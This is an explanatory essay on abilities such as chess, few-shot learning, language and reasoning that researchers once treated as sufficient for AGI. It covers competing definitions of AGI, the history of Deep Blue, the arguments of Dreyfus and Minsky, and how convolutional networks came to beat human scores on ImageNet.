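# Few-shot learning, general understanding and reasoning as milestones once considered sufficient for AGI

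## What does it mean to call an ability sufficient for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Researchers have never agreed on what exactly that requires, but since the 1950s many have named abilities, or tests of abilities, that would mark the arrival of AGI or the last step before it. Chess was an early example. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that AI developers keep solving what "we thought were the sufficient bottlenecks to AGI", and named "general understanding, few shot learning, reasoning". Patel defines AGI as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, and by his account it has not arrived.

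Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, assumes some familiarity with AI terms in the remark. Few-shot learning means doing a new task correctly after seeing only a handful of examples. Reasoning here means working through a problem in steps. Patel doesn't define "general understanding", but it roughly means making sense of ordinary language on any subject.

The systems in question are large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. This requires facts as well as grammar. For example, completing the sentence "The capital of Mongolia is" requires a fact about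 Mongolia. Pretraining therefore leaves the model with a great deal of knowledge about the world. Further training usually teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored in an agreed way. Most benchmarks are proxy tests, in which a score on, for example, some hundreds of mathematics problems stands for an ability that can't be measured directly, such as reasoning. Benchmarks also become less useful as they saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to the highest level yet observed and the differences between them are too small to tell from noise. Its index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²), which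 runs from 0 to 1. A gap as large as the uncertainty gives 0.37, and a gap half that size gives 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 showed saturation, the older ones more often. The definition doesn't involve human performance, since models can all exceed the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

### Necessary and sufficient

A condition is sufficient for something if it guarantees that thing, and necessary if the thing cannot exist without it. For example, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence". If that were right, being able to beat everyone at chess would be sufficient for general intelligence. Equivalently, general intelligence would be necessary for beating everyone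 at chess. The guess does not imply that chess is necessary for general intelligence, and it isn't, since many intelligent people have never learned to play.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to this passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after IBM's Deep Blue had played the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue played extraordinarily good moves, but it could not have explained what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It lost that match and won the rematch a year later, when it could still only play chess. This one counterexample is enough to show that beating the world champion at chess does not guarantee general intelligence.

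### Three claims in one word

The word "sufficient" can mislead, because a sufficient condition need not cause what it guarantees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates this with a seminar-goer called Lambert. Suppose the seminar is good whenever Lambert is present. His contributions may make it good, or he may have a knack for picking good seminars and sit through them in silence. In both cases we can infer from his presence that the seminar is good, but inviting him would help only in the first.

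The same distinction applies to claims about AGI milestones. Someone can treat passing a test as sufficient evidence of general intelligence without supposing that the tested ability produced that intelligence. Hofstadter's guess was of this kind, and so was Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, in which an interrogator exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing considered success in this game sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play it badly.

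A machine that passes the test but lacks the rest of general intelligence would refute an evidential claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, whether that machine has to exist depends on how strong the claim is. If passing is supposed to guarantee intelligence as a matter of logic, an imaginary machine is enough, and the philosopher Ned Block described one. Blockhead, as it is now called, stores a response to every possible input at every stage of a life, so it would behave exactly like a person while only looking things up. One can reply that Blockhead would be intelligent, but few are comfortable with that answer. Nobody could build Blockhead, however, because by one calculation a table covering just 50 conversational exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries.

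So Blockhead does little to weaken the more modest claim that, in the actual world, a machine that passes is very probably intelligent. The strength of that evidence depends on how the test is run. Passing many long games against expert judges is strong evidence, whereas passing one short game against a naive judge is weak evidence. Only real machines that pass by some narrower route could refute the modest claim, and ruling out giant look-up tables does not rule out every such route. Engineers found one for chess. For conversation, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2008) described two attitudes that both seemed well founded. Philosophers had mostly concluded that the test was hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition, yet denying intelligence to a machine that really passed would look like mere stubbornness.

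An ability can also be called sufficient as a cause, meaning that building it into a system will bring the other abilities with it. In an interview with George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, one that opens the way to a much broader capacity once a system has mastered it. The argument is that predicting text well requires knowledge of whatever the text is about, so a model trained only to predict text ends up able to attempt an open-ended range of other tasks.

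Musser objects to this, pointing out that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. The objection is weaker than it looks, because it shows that other abilities can survive without language, whereas the claim is that a machine gains those abilities when it masters language. Agüera y Arcas also replies that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. A machine that had mastered language but gained little else would refute the claim.

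Recognising such a case requires an agreed standard of mastery, which is hard to set because abilities develop gradually. Patel gives the example of few-shot learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3 in 2020. The model was remarkably good at picking up a task from examples but had not fully mastered the skill, and Patel thought there was still plenty of progress to make five years later. While mastery is incomplete, anyone who believes the causal claim can blame the missing abilities on that. The claim is testable only if its holder specifies the required level of mastery in advance.

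An ability can be evidence that a machine is general without being the cause of that generality. Engineers might assemble a machine from hundreds of separately built parts, such as one for arithmetic, one for planning and one for small talk. If it could answer expert interrogators well for hours, that would be good evidence of breadth, even though its command of language had not produced its other abilities. Conversely, an ability might lead to all the others only after years of further training, in which case a machine that had just acquired it would not yet be general.

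Calling an ability the bottleneck makes a different claim, that everything else needed for AGI is already in place and only this ability is missing. This fits what J. L. Mackie called an "INUS" condition, which he proposed is what a cause typically is. An INUS condition is insufficient by itself but is a necessary part of a larger set of conditions that is together sufficient, though some other set might also have been sufficient. Few-shot learning alone would not be enough for AGI, but it might have been expected to complete the set when added to broad knowledge and fluent language. This is the most natural way to read Patel's odd phrase "sufficient bottlenecks", since removing a bottleneck in the ordinary sense is necessary but doesn't guarantee the result.

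Two kinds of event would refute a claim that some ability is the last missing part of AGI. AGI might appear without the ability, which would show that it was never necessary. Or developers might supply the ability and find that AGI does not follow, which is what Patel reports. In the second case, the ability may have been as important as people thought, and they may only have been wrong about what else was missing.

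Patel's own writing shows how easily the meaning of "sufficient" can shift. Earlier in 2025, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* called continual learning, the acquisition of lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training has ended, "a huge bottleneck". By December, Patel was predicting significant progress on continual learning by 2030, but also that other abilities would then turn out to be missing. On that view, continual learning is necessary for AGI but is no longer the last missing ability. The December essay also makes a claim about evidence: seeing Google's Gemini 3 in 2020 would have made Patel certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. The essay does not identify anyone else in the "we" who thought the three abilities would be enough, so it is better evidence of Patel's expectations than of the field's.

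### Four definitions of AGI

These claims can't be checked until the people making them define AGI. OpenAI defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other writers adopt or attack this definition most often, but OpenAI does not always repeat it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

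Patel's definition is also about work. A system must be "able to completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs". That is a higher share than the "most" in OpenAI's charter, and complete automation leaves no part of a job to a human. But Patel's definition covers only knowledge work, while the charter's wording covers any paid work, including nursing and plumbing. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

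ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, rejects this approach. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans" and adapt to problems that neither it nor its developers have seen before. The idea comes from a 2019 paper by François Chollet, who defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its amount of experience, and how far the tasks are from that experience. ARC Prize considers automating most valuable work a useful goal but a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at any given task without making the system better at learning. For practical purposes, ARC Prize (2025) used the simpler criterion that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people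 and hard for AI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To measure this, the paper uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. They include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. Each counts for 10% of a total score, and 100% is AGI. Physical skills are left out. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a full score would not be a direct forecast of automation.

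One system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. A model trained at enormous expense on every task in every office job, one by one, might meet Patel's definition but fail ARC Prize's because it learned far less efficiently than a person. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person but had only just been switched on would meet ARC Prize's definition and fail Patel's. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current models are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions like those of ARC Prize and of Hendrycks and colleagues. The economic definitions could not be applied without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. Only one author did the scoring,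 but the point that one system can meet some definitions and fail others hardly depends on it, because the definitions measure different quantities.

What it means to call an ability sufficient also depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI is human-level efficiency in learning, that ability is sufficient by definition, and the only open question is whether a given test detects it. Under the ten-part definition, every ability is necessary and none is sufficient alone. Perfect reasoning contributes 10% of the score, and a system that excels at everything except storing new memories scores at most 90%. Reasoning could still be sufficient as a cause if it led to the other nine abilities, but whether it does is an empirical question about machines. The definitions from OpenAI and Patel don't mention any mental ability. Under them, calling few-shot learning or reasoning sufficient for AGI is a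 prediction about what work machines with that ability could do, and it could be wrong about what jobs involve as easily as about the machines.

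## Which abilities did researchers expect to be enough, and why?

Researchers were writing about chess as a test of machine thought before any computer could play a full game. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) recommended starting with chess because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor impossibly hard, and people generally think that playing it well takes thought. He argued that a skilful chess machine would force people either to "admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what they meant by thinking. He also hoped that the methods would help solve other problems, such as translation and logical deduction. This makes chess important but not sufficient, because the machine would only play chess, even if building it left its designers better prepared to build a translator.

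In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted the year before that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. The three stopped short of claiming that chess ability would be sufficient for general intelligence, since they hedged with "would seem" and referred only to the core of intellectual endeavor, not all of it. They were also describing what the builders would have discovered. Simon helped design a program that tried to imitate how a grandmaster thinks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* (1996), and success with that approach would have taught its builders something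 about human thought.

In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, which implies that beating everyone would be sufficient to show general intelligence. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on an overview, an ability to "jump out of the system" and look at it from outside. He thought that nobody could beat everyone at chess without this ability, and that a program which had it would not stay confined to chess but might get bored and ask to talk about poetry. This was not the consensus even then, and Davis remembered finding the prediction far-fetched at the time.

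### How a program can play chess without general intelligence

In principle, a machine could play chess without judgement. The game has no hidden information and no chance after the choice of colours, so every position is either a forced win for one side or a draw, and the machine could find out which by following every line of play to its end. Shannon calculated that this would take far too long in practice. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

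A practical program therefore looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is, using an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. In Shannon's example, each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn. A king is worth 200, more than everything else together, so no other gain can make up for losing it. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each legal move available to a side adds a tenth of a point. The value of the position is White's total minus Black's. If White is a rook up and two pawns down, has five more legal moves than Black and is otherwise level, the score is 5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 in White's favour. The estimate is meaningless in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a queen ahead for a single move, so the program has to keep looking ahead until the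 exchange is over.

The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that White picks the highest and Black the lowest. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies hold White to +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. Programmers call this procedure minimax. The program can avoid much of this work. Once it has found that the first move guarantees +1 and that some reply to the second move gives −7, it can skip Black's other replies to the second move, because White won't play that move. According to the Computer History Museum, this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, can reduce the effective number of choices at each step from 38 to 6 or fewer.

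IBM's Deep Blue applied these ideas on a very large scale. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, reported that their machine had 480 custom chess chips and averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov. Its evaluation function had over 8,000 features, where Shannon's had ten. In three minutes it could look about 12 half-moves ahead (six moves by each side) along every line, and it followed some forcing sequences further. By a rough calculation, looking 12 half-moves ahead with 38 choices at each would mean searching about 9 × 10^18 positions without pruning, far more than the 23 billion or so the machine could search in three minutes. If pruning left 6 choices at each half-move, the total would be about 2 billion.

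Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Accounts differ on how much of the win was due to speed. The Computer History Museum attributes it mainly to faster hardware running techniques that were mostly twenty years old. Programs with more human chess knowledge had been losing to faster ones for years, because their rules of thumb discarded the occasional brilliant move that looked bad. But Campbell and colleagues judged after the 1996 defeat that the search was already good enough. They more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of their time on the evaluation function, partly to correct faults that Kasparov had exposed. Deep Blue therefore contained a good deal of human chess knowledge, but that knowledge was put there by its designers and was of no use outside chess.

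### What people concluded from Deep Blue

Hofstadter gave up his guess about chess before Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had won only the opening game, he said in a story printed by The Spokesman-Review, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He explained that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. He now believed that music and literature required the kind of thought he had once believed chess did.

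Davis tried to defend part of the 1979 passage by pointing to Kasparov's win in 1996. Kasparov had stepped back from individual moves and worked out where the machine was weak, which is much the same ability Hofstadter had described. Davis added that abstraction would still matter even if a later program beat a player who relied on it. A program did so in 1997. Abstraction may still be essential to general intelligence, but winning at chess is no longer evidence of abstraction.

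Simon still maintained that Deep Blue was thinking. He told the same reporter that human thought consists of recognition and selective search, and that Deep Blue used both in different proportions. He admitted that he had been wrong in 1957 and had not foreseen how much brute force would contribute. The philosopher John Searle replied that chess is mathematically trivial, because every position has an optimal move, and that human intelligence requires consciousness. Both could accept every fact about how the machine worked, and neither was arguing that it was generally intelligent. Simon was prepared to say that any computer that searches selectively thinks to some degree, so by his definition thinking requires much less than AGI.

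Kasparov's reaction shows how hard it is to judge a program's method from its moves. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described a pawn sacrifice in the first game of 1996 as "a wonderful and extremely human move", since he could see no forced way for the machine to win the pawn back. But a program can find by calculation the same move that a person finds by judgement. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* compared the result with arithmetic. People need their minds to do sums, yet when a calculator does them we conclude that sums don't require a mind. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord proposed creativity, such as the ability to write fiction, as a truer test, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. In Shannon's terms, Hofstadter, Searle and Bringsjord all chose to narrow the concept of thinking.

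John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had once thought chess a central problem for the field. But after Deep Blue, according to the Computer History Museum, he objected that the work had produced no new theory of how to imitate human intelligence. He also pointed out that chess programs rely on a property of the game, the limited branching of its move tree. Still, Shannon's idea of using chess as a wedge into other problems partly succeeded. Search is now a basic technique of computing, and GPS apps use it to find routes, but programmers had to adapt it to each new problem.

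Hofstadter has since changed his view of the episode again. In the interview *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Kasparov's defeat among the "unreachable goals" that AI had started reaching at an accelerating pace. This is compatible with his 1996 verdict, since a series of narrow successes can be alarming even if none of them required thought.

### Dreyfus's objection

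The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing since the 1960s that success on problems of this kind would not lead to general intelligence. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him to assess the work of Newell and Simon. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that Newell and Simon had shown that computers could solve specific types of problem, but had given no evidence of insight into intelligence itself.

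In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) named three human ways of processing information that digital programs lacked. The first was fringe consciousness, a dim awareness of things that may be relevant before attending to them. A chess player, for example, may sense that one corner of the board matters before analysing any moves there. The second was the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. The third was a tolerance for ambiguity, as when a listener understands a vague remark well enough to act on it. Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and concluded that only two did not require these abilities. He argued that progress in the other two would require a completely different sort of computer, and that the human brain was the only existing example.

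Dreyfus claimed that certain abilities are necessary, and he also argued against milestones in general. According to The New York Review of Books, he rejected the principle that going from simple problems to complex ones is just a matter of more of the same. If he was right, solving any number of puzzles and games would be no evidence that the next one could be solved soon.

Dreyfus had cited the failure to produce a chess champion as a sign of trouble for AI, because he thought the shortcuts needed for such a complex game would sooner or later depend on human abilities that programs lacked. He allowed that how far programs could get without those abilities was an empirical question, and Deep Blue showed that they could reach world-championship level. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had identified this weakness early. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused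 Dreyfus of treating a failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. But Dreyfus's broader view, that a program could solve a hard problem and reveal little about intelligence, describes Deep Blue rather well. He and Hofstadter both wrongly assumed that the best chess required something distinctively human, though they disagreed about whether a computer could have it.

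### Combinations and raw materials

Other founders of the field named several abilities rather than one. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky divided the subject into five areas: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He put them in that order because each was meant to make up for the limits of the ones before. A machine that doesn't know how to solve a problem can search through possible answers, but there are usually far too many. Pattern recognition lets it classify the problem and try only methods that suit that kind. Learning directs the search using what worked earlier. Planning breaks a long search into several short ones, and induction produces general statements about things the machine has not yet met.

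Marvin Minsky's figures for planning show why the combination mattered. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, a blind search may take 10^20 trials. If the machine can first identify four evenly spaced intermediate goals, it faces five searches of four steps each, and 5 × 10^4 trials are enough. But a planner still needs ways to recognise promising goals and search between them, so planning does little without the other abilities.

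Minsky thought no single ability was sufficient, writing that "in no one of these will we find the seat of intelligence." He expected every simple, unitary idea for building an intelligent machine to fail at some modest level of difficulty, but he was confident that complex combinations of such devices would eventually produce programs of great problem-solving ability. So he thought each ability was important, and that together they might be sufficient for problem-solving if someone combined them properly. He doubted that "intelligence" meant anything more definite than that, and suggested that the word covers performances that people respect but do not understand. If so, no ability could be a permanent mark of intelligence, because people would stop calling it intelligent once someone explained it.

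In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They were describing a kind of machine rather than an ability. A physical symbol system stores patterns, arranges them into larger structures, and creates, changes, copies and destroys those structures over time. The structures can stand for objects in the world or for procedures that the machine can carry out. By "general intelligent action", they meant behaviour with the same scope as a person's, suited to the system's goals and surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. That is close to what people now mean by AGI.

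Newell and Simon used "necessary" in its usual sense, meaning that any system with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough system of this kind "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence". Ordinary general-purpose computers come very close to fitting the description. A computer running a payroll in 1976 was not intelligent, but it didn't contradict the hypothesis, which was only that someone could have programmed a big enough machine to be intelligent. The hypothesis doesn't predict that any particular achievement will bring general intelligence with it.

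Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Their evidence was the growing range of tasks that programs could do and the success of symbol-based models in psychology. They also said there is no single "intelligence principle". Their second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating possible solutions, testing them, and using rules of thumb to decide what to try next. But a search needs a problem space, which is a way of representing the possible situations and the moves between them. They acknowledged that how a machine could construct one for a new situation was still a research question. In chess the rules supply the problem space, which is largely why chess was easier for machines than it looked.

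### "AI-complete"

The slang term "AI-complete" most directly expressed the idea that one ability would bring all the others. Fanya Montalvo coined it by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. In a 1987 dissertation on programs that daydream, Erik Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem and wrote that if researchers could solve any one problem in AI, "we could solve all the others". Other candidates for AI-complete problems included computer vision, natural language understanding, translation, driving, and coping with unexpected events in the real world.

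NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it. One problem in NP is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A computer can quickly rewrite the map as a logical formula, with conditions such as "France and Spain are not both red", that can be satisfied exactly when the map can be coloured. A fast method for satisfying formulas would therefore give a fast method for colouring maps. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a computer can convert every problem in NP into a formula in this way.

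Nobody has proved anything comparable about AI-complete problems. Proving that translation is AI-complete in this sense would require a procedure that turns any driving situation into a text, then turns the translation of that text back into movements of the steering wheel. It would also require exact definitions of both problems, and nobody has exactly defined what makes a translation good or what a driver may encounter. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later proposed a formal definition of AI-completeness, which requires that a fast algorithm can convert any AI problem into an AI-complete one, and suggested Turing's test as the defining example. His definition sets out what a proof would have to establish, but it doesn't make everyday problems such as translation and driving any more exact.

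Without such proofs, calling a task AI-complete is a guess that nobody will find a way to do it without general intelligence. Hofstadter had made the same guess about chess. The guess may be much more plausible for language than for chess, because a text can be about anything, and Agüera y Arcas relies on that difference when he describes language as "AGI-complete". But the guess still has to be tested separately for each task. The term also served as a warning, and the *Jargon File*, a dictionary of programmers' slang, described AI-complete problems as just too hard.

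### Did anyone think that one ability would be enough?

Some researchers expected a single ability to be enough, but fewer than Patel's "we" suggests. Hofstadter thought beating everyone at chess would be enough, Mueller thought solving any problem in AI would be, and Turing thought conversation was enough, at least as evidence of thinking. Newell, Shaw and Simon came close to making this claim about chess in 1958, but they hedged it. Shannon claimed only that chess was a good place to start. Minsky denied that one mechanism would be enough, and by 1976 so did Newell and Simon. None of them proposed that learning from a few examples would be enough by itself. Learning and induction were two of Minsky's five areas, and Brenden Lake and colleagues, who argued for learning from few examples in 2016, also presented it as one ingredient among several.

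Sceptics' arguments are probably one source of the simplified claim that researchers once expected certain abilities to be enough for AGI. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983), who warned readers that he was a partisan in this history, observed that in each period people denied machines whatever mental ability seemed problematic at the time. In the 1940s it was purpose, and in the 1950s it was intelligence. In the 1960s, after programs had begun to solve problems, people occasionally said that machines could never really learn. Someone who says that machines will never be intelligent because they can't learn is treating learning as necessary for intelligence. People can easily misremember this as a promise that a machine that learned would be intelligent, even if nobody made that promise.

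## How did machines learn to recognise patterns, and what was still missing?

Pattern recognition came second on Minsky's list, after search, and letters were an obvious place to start. A program can compare a scanned character with a stored template for each letter. This works well for a single printed typeface but badly for handwriting, because one person's A may overlap less with another person's A than with an H. Other programs checked for features such as crossbars and closed loops, but someone had to choose the features, and a test for closed loops would miss an A with a gap at the top.

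Choosing the features is the main difficulty in the puzzles that the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in *Pattern Recognition* (English translation 1970). Each puzzle has six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state a rule that separates them. One puzzle separates elongated shapes from compact ones. In another, every shape has a narrow neck, horizontal on the left and vertical on the right. Few people have ever sorted shapes by the direction of their necks, so the solver has to come up with a new feature for this puzzle. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) gives the average person's score as about 47 out of 99.

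Seeing usually feels easy, which misled researchers about how hard it would be for machines. Early programs could play checkers and solve algebra problems, and many prominent researchers assumed that vision would soon follow. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that adult-level performance on intelligence tests was comparatively easy to get from a computer, while "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement were difficult or impossible. He argued that this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, arose because evolution had been improving perception for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought was a recent trick that only seemed hard. He also thought that deliberate reasoning works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it, which would make perception necessary for general intelligence.

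The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and does not predict which ones will be hard. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the examples that come to mind make the pattern look stronger than it is.

### How a convolutional network learns

The method that eventually worked lets the machine find its own features. A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small grids of weights, for example 3 by 3. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the results, then repeats this across the image.

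Suppose a filter's weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right. On a patch of uniform brightness, the products cancel and the result is 0. On a patch with brightness 10 in the left column and 200 in the right, the result is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. This filter therefore detects vertical edges between dark and light, wherever they are in the image.

The network typically sets negative results to zero, and some layers keep only the largest result in each small block, so that the exact position of a feature matters less. The results from many filters become the input to the next layer, where a filter might respond to two edges that meet at a corner. Each layer draws on a wider area of the original image than the one before. The last layer produces a score z for every category, and the network turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of e^z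 over all categories.

The weights start out random, so the network's first probabilities are useless. For each labelled training image, the training program computes a loss, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. For an image labelled "leopard", the loss is 4.6 if the network gave "leopard" a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if it gave 90%. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back through the layers to calculate how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, then continues with more images.

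Edge detectors form during training, without being programmed in, because they help reduce the loss. By 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a network of this kind to read handwritten digits from ZIP codes. Recognising everyday objects in photographs required much larger networks and far more labelled images.

### The ImageNet record

The annual ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, including more than 100 kinds of dog. Programs could make five guesses for each test image, and an image counted as an error if none matched its label. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won in 2012 with a network that became known as AlexNet. It had five convolutional layers and 60 million weights (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). The team's error rate was 15.3%, or 16.4%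 without outside training data, and the runner-up's was 26.2%, according to the organisers' account (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). In 2014 all the top entrants relied heavily on convolutional networks, and Google's GoogLeNet won with an error rate of 6.7%.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues) reported an error rate of 4.94% from a combination of six networks, the first published result below the estimated human error of 5.1%. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported 4.82% soon afterwards.

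The "human level" on ImageNet was the performance of one well-practised person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people label test images using a web page that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures of each. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 at an average of about one a minute and made 5.1% errors. The other practised on only 100, labelled 258 and made 12.0% errors. With 1,500 images, the sampling error alone is about one percentage point either way, so the difference between 4.94% and 5.1% is much too small to show that the networks were better than even the more practised person.

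The better annotator and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes. Failing to tell apart similar breeds and species accounted for 37% of the annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Another 24% of the annotator's errors came from not realising that the right category was on the list. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, caused 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognised easily.

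The labels were also too unreliable to establish such small differences. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images, which are separate from the contest's test images, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category. Allowing five guesses only partly solves this problem.

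### Accuracy without human-like seeing

Many researchers believed that the later layers of these networks combined edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked one of 16 categories, and four networks classified the same images. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

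A network can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. One that saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fitted together, still had the right label among its five guesses for 70% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the images in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. On these, a network limited to the same small patches managed only 10%, even when trained on the repainted images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79%, and its preference for shape in the conflict test rose from 22% to 81%. The bias towards texture therefore came largely from the training images, since ResNet-50 could learn to use shape when texture no longer helped.

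Later work has disputed how much of this was about texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the conflict images are hard even for people to recognise. It also pointed out that a model identifying 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same bias score as one identifying 80% and 20%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of setting them against each other, and concluded that the networks relied mainly on local shape. This weakens the claim about texture but fits the result with small patches, because in both cases the networks used local detail more than people do.

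Training on language as well as images seems to have narrowed the gap. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the conflict images to models that combine a language model with an image encoder. On multiple-choice questions, the models chose shape over texture 53% to 74% of the time, much more often than ResNet-50 but less often than people.

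Networks trained only for vision also had trouble recognising objects from unusual viewpoints. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed 51 objects upright and rotated, without backgrounds, and offered two possible names for each picture. The five vision-only networks were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best of them got only 70.1% of the rotated ones right, where guessing would give 50%. People got 98.9%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated views because they fooled another network. On the remaining rotated views, the best network scored 82% and people were still close to 100%.

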